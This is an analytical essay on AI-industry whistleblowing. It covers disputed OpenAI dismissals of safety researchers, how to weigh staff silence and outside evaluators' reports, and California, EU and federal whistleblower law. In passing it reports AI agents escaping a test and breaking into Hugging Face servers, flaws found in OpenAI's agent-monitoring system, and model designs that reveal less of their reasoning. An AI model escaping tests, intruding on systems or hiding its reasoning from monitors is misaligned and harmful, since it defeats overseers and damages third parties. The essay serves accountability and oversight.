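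Made-up figures show how much the risk of signing could matter. Suppose that the companies employ 15,000 people and that 20% of them are seriously worried. If signing is risky, 0.4% of the worried employees and 0.01% of the others sign, which gives about 13 names. If signing is safe, 30% of the worried employees and 4% of the others sign, which gives 1,380. Employees' beliefs are the same in both cases. The safe letter has 900 worried signatories instead of 12, but they make up only 65% of its names, compared with 91% for the risky letter.

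Belief in the warnings probably spread as well. Earlier in July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. We can't tell from the growth in signatures how much came from new worry and how much from the lower risk of signing. Comparing companies might help. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* names Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among those who want to press ahead at full speed, so a signature from one of his employees may be more informative than one from an Anthropic employee. However, Meta's chief scientist also signed.

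The 1,386 signatories also endorsed a view about policy, not an account of something they had seen. Most of them presumably learned about the Hugging Face attack from the same reports as everyone else. The statement is good evidence that many insiders want the option of a slowdown, but much weaker evidence about what happens inside any one company.

Current staff at Anthropic spoke openly again in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he said. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. His support was evidence of what researchers believe, but it probably took less courage than it would have at another company, because Anthropic has long presented itself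 as the company most concerned about safety.

### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had dismissed people in disputed circumstances before October 2026. In April 2024 it fired researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

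In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* grouped her case with a researcher who had resigned over advertising and an engineer who had posted about the existential threat from AI. The three complaints were about different issues, so none corroborates another.

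The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had all worked on safety. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team and had coined the term "pacing".

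The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is a *Wall Street Journal* report, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a way to check what the models are doing. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies discussed new designs for models that would write out less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni and others wrote a similar one inside OpenAI. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

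On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had set messages to disappear in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI dismissed all three researchers in simultaneous meetings. They deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

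The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October urging OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside safety assessors, ensure people can still monitor its most advanced models, and let its researchers talk openly with safety researchers elsewhere. They wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They also asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside groups.

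ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's reply of 9 October. The company said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It agreed with the letter about monitoring, said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and wrote, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns."

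### How far the two accounts conflict

| | What the researcher says OpenAI gave as the reason | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels" | It has not linked the dismissals to communication with METR |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Its researchers often work with such organisations |
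| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | It had no problem with the access itself |

Wang says that OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for work, and that she had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, but it has not published any details. The researchers say it also did not give them a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

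The lack of an explanation makes the company's account impossible to check, but it is only weak evidence that the account is false. Employers often keep the reasons for a dismissal private, and OpenAI could not easily describe a leak of secret model designs without revealing more about them.

Some evidence also favours the company. OpenAI's chief scientist signed the same statement on pacing as Wang, and had publicly raised concerns about models that nobody can monitor. The researchers had criticised OpenAI openly without losing their jobs. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what it did, but glad that he was allowed to say so. If OpenAI were punishing opinions, it would be hard to explain why it tolerated these for so long.

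The two accounts may also partly describe the same conduct. A company can sincerely believe that it never punishes people for raising concerns and still dismiss them for how they discussed those concerns with outsiders. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers might call the same chats a normal part of safety work, and Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If so, the main disagreement is about whether OpenAI had clear rules and applied them evenly. The messages might have settled what the researchers shared, but any that have disappeared can't be used as evidence for either side.

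Counting the sources on each side doesn't help much. Each researcher is a first-hand witness to what OpenAI told them, and those three accounts are partly independent. But they wrote their letter together and share an interest in concluding that the stated reasons for their dismissals were a pretext, so on that point they count for little more than one source. OpenAI's internal memo and public statement likewise come from a single organisation defending its decision. Mowshowitz says that most outsiders who discussed the dispute believed the researchers because of OpenAI's track record. That record is a fair reason for suspicion, but agreement among outsiders who all rely on it is not further evidence.

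### Why colleagues may say less even if OpenAI is right

An employee deciding whether to raise a concern has to estimate the risk before the facts about the dismissals are known. In the earlier decision rule, an employee compared an expected gain of 30 from reporting with an expected harm of 20, based on a 10% chance of retaliation. Suppose this employee would raise the 10% to 30% if the October dismissals were retaliation, and leave it unchanged if they were not. The expected harm is then 20 plus 40 times the probability that they were retaliation. It exceeds 30 once that probability passes 25%, so an employee who thinks OpenAI is probably telling the truth may still stay silent.

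Earlier disputes add to the effect. An employee who thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI retaliated in each of the three episodes (Aschenbrenner's dismissal, the executive's dismissal and the October dismissals) would put the chance of at least one case of retaliation at 87.5% if the episodes were independent. The episodes probably aren't independent, since the same company made all three decisions. If OpenAI either always retaliates or never does, the chance is 50%, still well above 25%.

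Even employees who accept OpenAI's explanation have a reason to be careful. If the three dismissed employees broke rules about sensitive information while working with outside researchers, someone else doing the same work could break them by accident. OpenAI says it will remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but nobody outside the investigation knows how the company distinguishes a mistake from a breach of trust. Clear written rules would reduce this worry whether or not the dismissals were fair.

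The researchers' own warnings may also frighten people. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* quotes Wang's message to her former colleagues: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". An employee who believes Wang will be more afraid, even if Wang is wrong about why OpenAI dismissed her. The company's assurances can't easily undo this fear because, as Mowshowitz points out, it would claim to support open discussion whether or not it did. He argues that it needs to do something demanding enough to be credible, such as showing people who work closely with outside assessors that this won't harm their careers.

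There is little direct evidence that staff have become more fearful. Korbak told the *Journal* that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is plausible but second-hand, and the researchers may all have heard it from the same few people. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang worried employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on", but this is a prediction.

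### What their silence is worth

Soon after the letter appeared, Mowshowitz observed that people at OpenAI had not commented on the dispute at all. Their silence is little evidence either that they were afraid or that they saw nothing wrong. If the dismissals were retaliation, frightened colleagues would stay silent. If OpenAI had good reasons, most colleagues would not know them, and the few who did would have a duty to keep them confidential. If the chance of silence were 95% in the first case and 90% in the second, the silence would multiply the odds of retaliation by only 1.06.

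Public support from employees would also have been weak evidence, because supporting their employer was safe. Open criticism from a current OpenAI employee would have been more informative, if that person knew the facts of the case.

Employees who say nothing in public may still have raised warnings in private. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter about the dismissals that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October. The letter cites a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the report, executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

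If this account is right, an outsider who took the lack of public warnings before July as evidence of good monitoring was mistaken. The two employees had warned managers, who had a deadline. Colleagues who know about that exchange may stay silent even if they don't fear retaliation, because they may conclude that reporting achieves nothing. According to the members of Congress, OpenAI did not mention the warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter. They asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to say by 13 November whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

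On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. This is some evidence that people close to the work had not gone completely silent nearly eight weeks after the dismissals. But the number of sources doesn't measure how many employees share the worry, and sources who sat in the same meetings may be passing on the same few conversations. The story also covers two companies, so it can't show whether OpenAI's staff became more or less willing to speak.

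### Surveys of AI staff

An anonymous survey could measure fear more directly than these episodes, but existing surveys are weak. Wilson and colleagues report that an anonymous survey by OAISIS/Third Opinion, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, found that some staff did not know how to report concerns or feared retaliation for doing so. One employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective way to raise an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more structured channel.

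The report shows that some AI employees are afraid, but it gives no sample size or percentages, so it doesn't show how many. It also argues for a law to protect whistleblowers, which gave its writers a reason to choose the most worrying answers. The first quotation is still useful because it suggests that a company could have frightened staff without dismissing anyone.

Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a study with a headline figure of 82% and attributes the silence to fear of reputational damage. Applying that figure to OpenAI or Anthropic would be a mistake, because "AI workers" can include people at thousands of ordinary firms, and worrying about looking foolish in a meeting is different from worrying about dismissal.

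A survey by AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, is closer to what a listener would want. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. The survey is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them, and how their companies handle concerns. AIWI has promised a report on the findings.

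People choose whether to take the survey, so those with a grievance may be more likely to answer, while the most frightened may not answer at all. These biases push in opposite directions, and nobody can tell which is larger. AIWI promises that it collects no metadata, but when it explains how it will detect fake responses, it says that it monitors "metadata on survey completion". The contradiction may have a harmless explanation, but a worried employee who notices it could reasonably abandon the survey.

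AIWI says it won't compare companies, which may make employers less hostile to the survey. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, says one AI company had already sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over an earlier campaign. But without a comparison, the survey can't test whether the October dismissals frightened OpenAI's staff more than staff elsewhere.

OpenAI could test whether its staff feel free to speak by having an outside institute ask them if they would feel safe raising a concern or talking to an assessor, with random noise added to the answers as in the Bangladeshi factories. Nobody asked these questions at OpenAI before October, so there are no earlier answers to compare with. The company would therefore need to repeat the survey over time and find another company willing to ask the same questions. If OpenAI is right that its staff feel free to speak, the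 survey would be much better evidence of that than its statements have been.

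## Contractors, outside testers and the law on AI whistleblowers

An outside institute that surveyed OpenAI's staff for the company would depend on OpenAI for pay and access, and many people who test AI models are in the same position. Three testers who each publish a reassuring report may have run their tests separately but still relied on the same company for pay, access or permission to publish.

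Suppose an independent tester reports no serious flaw 30% of the time if a model has one and 90% of the time if it doesn't. Three such reports multiply the odds of a flaw by (0.3 / 0.9)³ = 0.037, which lowers a starting probability of 50% to under 4%. Now add an even chance that the company would have edited any serious criticism out of all three:

- If the model has a flaw: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3³ = 0.514
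- If it does not: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.865

The ratio is 0.59, and the probability of a flaw falls only to 37%. Reassuring reports are weak evidence here, as silence was under shared fear. A critical report still has the full ratio of 0.7 / 0.1 = 7, because it could appear only if the company had not removed the criticism.

The influence on outside testers is usually milder than censorship. A tester who hopes for another contract might soften a conclusion or leave out a doubtful finding without being asked.

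### Contractors

AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and other safety evaluations, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A company that dislikes a contractor's complaint can let the contract run out instead of dismissing the contractor.

Retaliation against contractors is hard to recognise because contracts also lapse for other reasons. Suppose that half of all contracts lapse anyway, that only 2% of employees lose their jobs over the same period, and that a company which retaliates always gets rid of the person who complained. A colleague who starts with a 10% suspicion that the company retaliates should raise it to 85% after an employee who complained loses their job, but only to 18% after a contractor does. One lapsed contract should therefore frighten colleagues less than one dismissal. But it also gives the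 contractor much weaker evidence for a court, and contractors who know how easily a company can replace them may keep quiet even if they haven't seen it happen to someone else.

People who label training data or rate a model's answers often work for an outside agency. Either the agency or the AI company can end their work, and each can say the other made the decision.

Confidentiality terms add a further restriction. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information in its reports without the AI company's consent. Such terms are normal in the technology industry, but they restrict an evaluation firm more than a software supplier, because the evaluation firm's main product is a public judgment of its customer.

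### Testing without permission

Researchers can also test a released model through an ordinary account, without a contract. In 2024 more than 200 researchers signed an open letter, *A Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation*, because companies' terms of service often prohibited such research. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney among the companies with such terms. The companies could suspend a researcher's account or sue, and researchers often had no formal way to appeal a suspension.

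An account suspension can disrupt more than the test that provoked it, since many researchers need the same account for other work. If many researchers hear about one suspension, it can also become a source of shared fear.

The signatories asked companies for legal and technical protection for good-faith research and a direct way to report flaws. In ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance complained that researchers had an effect only through "gotcha" moments, when they caught a company unprepared. A tester who has to embarrass a company to be heard has more reason to fear its reaction.

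After their safe-harbour proposal, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed coordinated reporting of flaws. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) describes a standard report form and recommends that developers build systems for receiving reports from outsiders as well as contracted evaluators. A company would commit not to take legal action against a researcher unless there was evidence that the researcher had broken its rules of engagement.

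A promise not to sue would remove much of the legal uncertainty, but the company would still write the rules. If the rules banned automated data collection, for instance, a researcher who ran thousands of test questions might remain unprotected. The company could also still close a researcher's account, which is why the earlier letter also called for technical protection.

Companies can make exceptions for safety work without adopting a safe harbour. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025 for breaking its terms, it said it would still allow access for evaluation and safety, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*. A graduate student with a suspended account couldn't make a public dispute of a refusal, as OpenAI probably could have, and so needs a rule that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

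### Testers inside the company

In late 2026, AI companies announced much deeper access, but only for evaluators they had chosen. The best known is METR, which examined the Hugging Face attack with help from Redwood Research.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) shows how a company can influence a report without dictating it. The investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits, and Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. METR and Redwood also said they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and that in drafting and redacting it they considered the risk of deterring developers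 from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact the text, withdraw the arrangement or limit future access. The objection is too strong as a judgment of the findings, which did OpenAI a lot of harm. Hindustan Times credits the report with laying the groundwork for a national panic over AI safety. But the commenter is right about the incentive, and METR and Redwood said it had affected their judgment. Readers can't tell how a report by people with no future access to protect would have differed.

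OpenAI also ran a pilot from 21 July to 11 August in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested its system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary that the company could redact. Unlike in some previous evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some findings, but readers cannot tell how important they were. The summary still described serious vulnerabilities, so OpenAI did not remove everything unfavourable. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

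In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text.

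Ten days later, Anthropic gave six METR staff what it called employee-like access. They received company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces many of the terms.

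| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Two people, for three weeks | Six people, for four months |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI selects |
| Company's power over the text | No veto, but can require narrow redactions | Can redact a broad summary | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
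| Evaluators can discuss the redactions | Yes, without revealing the content | Not independently | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |

The right to discuss redactions matters a lot because an evaluator's statement that a company removed nothing important is informative when the evaluator is free to say otherwise. Readers can learn very little from the absence of a complaint if the evaluator isn't allowed to make one.

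METR also reads material that it can't publish. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its staff saw five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's risk report. They tried to indicate where such evidence had influenced their conclusions, so readers know where they still have to trust METR's judgment.

Excluding model architecture could leave a serious gap. The designs that worried OpenAI's dismissed researchers would let models reason without writing as much down. At Anthropic, METR might notice from a model's output that it was writing down less of its reasoning, but be unable to find out why or whether the next model would be worse.

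### How staff speak to an evaluator

An embedded evaluator relies on employees as witnesses, so employees' fear can affect the evaluator's report even if the evaluator isn't afraid. Companies have discussed having their own staff observe evaluators at work to prevent leaks, but an employee who talks in front of an observer is effectively talking to the employer. In October, METR proposed that developers adopt private staff interviews.

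Apollo's terms at OpenAI are stricter. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation requirement guards against publishing an employee's mistake as fact, but asking for confirmation would probably show OpenAI what the employee had said. If only a few people could have known it, the company might also work out who had spoken.

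Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for choosing which staff evaluators can speak to and, in many cases, requiring that it approve individual team members. The magazine isn't a neutral critic, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's announcement supports the point about staff. If a company picks ten contented employees for interviews, their agreement is weak evidence of what the hundreds it didn't pick think.

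Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that the November agreements fall short of that promise. The evaluators have no access to the internal messaging system, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than the one METR had proposed. But this is only a first phase, and OpenAI offers some evaluators source code, training data and unreleased models, which no outsider could otherwise test.

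### Who pays, and who promotes

An evaluator with plenty of money can still depend on companies for access to unreleased models. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so losing one company's business might not threaten its survival, but losing that access would end much of its work.

Smaller evaluators may worry more about pay. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. This would make it harder for one company to punish a critic by withholding payment, but all the evaluators would then depend on the same industry. Money from governments or foundations would reduce that dependence, though it wouldn't give evaluators access to the companies' models.

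Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers. Those on the lowest tier need its approval to publish, while those on the upper two don't. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest tier, and Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after its current review. A company can reasonably want to know an evaluator before trusting it with secrets, but an evaluator hoping for promotion has a reason to be agreeable until it is promoted. SecureBio publishes its own rules for independent assessment, which let readers check whether it has kept to them.

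A company has less leverage over an outside tester whose report also covers other companies. METR obtained access from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). If one of them had withdrawn, METR could still have reported on the other three, and readers would have wondered why the fourth was missing. However, METR's reports are still not independent of each other, because the same small organisation may repeat its mistakes at every company.

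### The case for confidentiality

Some secrecy protects the public, because a full account of how agents could escape monitoring might help an attacker, at least until the company fixed the problem. Anthropic also argues, in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), that details of its training and computing power are commercially sensitive, and that deep access for a few evaluators is better than shallow information for everyone. It compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners inside the largest banks.

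The comparison with bank inspections is a good argument for confidential access but a weaker one for the current arrangement, because Anthropic chose METR, while a bank can't choose its regulator or end the inspection.

Leaks are also a risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, although it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. Companies also worry that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival, so they have discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Such a rule would protect designs but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

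These concerns can justify a company in withholding particular facts, but not in preventing evaluators from saying that a redaction mattered, since evaluators can say so without revealing the redacted material.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first US state law written to protect whistleblowers at companies that build the most powerful AI models. The EU applies its 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of its AI Act. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still pending in December 2026.

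| | SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees | Employees, the self-employed, and staff of contractors and suppliers | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Breaches of the law and, for some safety staff, catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security vulnerabilities, and substantial and specific dangers |
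| Protection | Lawsuits and court orders, with the burden of proof shifted to the employer | A ban on retaliation, including cancelling a contract for services | A ban on retaliation, with six years to make a claim |

Under SB 53, any employee can report a breach of the law, including a company's failure to follow its own published safety framework. Only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" can report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. LawAI says this definition could cover anyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that courts may have to decide. Employees who don't know whether the law covers them have the same reason to stay silent.

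The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve help with weapons such as biological ones, a serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. An employee who thinks monitoring is too weak may not know how many people could be harmed as a result.

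Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, which employees may use in good faith. But an employee is protected from retaliation only with "reasonable cause to believe" that the report is correct. If the employee's identity leaks, someone who reported honestly but on weak evidence could have no claim, despite having followed the rules.

Lawyers disagree about what a successful claim is worth. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) and LawAI both say employees can recover damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages, which would lead to more litigation. The state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, according to LawAI, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500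 million.

### How SB 53 lost its contractors

An earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the final law does not cover contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had sought. The law therefore excludes many of the red-teamers and evaluators who are most likely to find a dangerous flaw.

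The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed a large coalition behind the bill, including Anthropic, but warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on amendments printed late the previous week. The list therefore doesn't show that every supporter accepted the narrowing.

Some contractors might still qualify as employees. LawAI thinks a person who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are an employee. Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider their service providers too, because California defines "employee" broadly and can hold joint employers liable. But contractors need to know whether they qualify before they decide whether to report.

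Out of Control's *More on SB 53* argues against adding whistleblower protections, on the grounds that California already had significant general ones and that the new ones have serious side effects. California law already forbade employers to stop staff from reporting breaches of the law to the authorities, but it did not cover dangers that were still legal, which are the ones AI researchers most often warn about.

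### The federal bill

The federal bill would close part of this gap by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, give the example of an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and told a government body. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee at all. Koch's organisation campaigns for such laws, but the example is fair.

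Accounts of the bill differ on whether it covers contractors. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says it does. Sayidali and colleagues attribute that protection to a nearly identical amendment that two senators proposed to the annual defence bill in June 2026.

Neither version had become law by the start of December. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and that the House version has been in committee since May 2025 without a markup, the session at which members amend and vote on a bill. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November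 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what they will do on AI.

Even if it passes, the bill may do little for outside evaluators. A law against dismissing or demoting people doesn't oblige OpenAI to invite METR back after a METR researcher, who is employed by METR, reports a problem. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation either, even when they take part in a government investigation. The EU's ban on cancelling contracts for services comes closest to protecting them, but it doesn't cover an evaluator who warns of a danger that breaks no EU rule.

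### Where to report an incident

SB 53 also created a channel for reporting incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident there within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public, including contractors and outside testers, can also report incidents, but doing so doesn't protect them from retaliation. The definition of a critical safety incident also mostly requires that harm has already happened. Employees can also call the state Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

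*SB 53* exempts individual reports from public records law, so the public will learn little from them. The office will instead publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Confidentiality should make people more willing to report, but a rising total will be as hard to interpret as the number of pilots' reports to NASA.

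It is also unclear what a report achieves. LawAI says that the office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law. The Attorney General has, however, shown that he will sue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California filed a case against OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

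There is no comparable federal channel yet. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, except those that occur during red-teaming or other structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside such a test, so a company might argue that it didn't have to report the attack. In October, about 400 scientists called for an international body with a registry of significant security incidents, which they said should eventually be public (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026).

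### What to ask when test reports agree

A reader with several matching reports on an AI model should find out who could have ended each author's access or pay. Three reports from evaluators who all need the same company's permission are weaker evidence than two from evaluators who don't, such as a researcher using an ordinary account and a university with its own funding.

It also matters who edited the text. A company's corrections can improve a report, but it helps to know whether the company could remove findings, whether the authors were free to disclose any removals, and whether the company chose the staff they interviewed. If a report doesn't mention any of this, readers should allow for the possibility that the company had final control over the text.

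It also helps to know what happened to previous critics. OpenAI's treatment of outside evaluators is fairly encouraging. After METR published a damaging report in August, the company signed another agreement with it in November, though a narrower one than METR wanted. It is more worrying for staff that the company dismissed Korbak, METR's contact during that investigation, in October. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, employees will probably have heard about it by the time the next evaluator asks to interview them.
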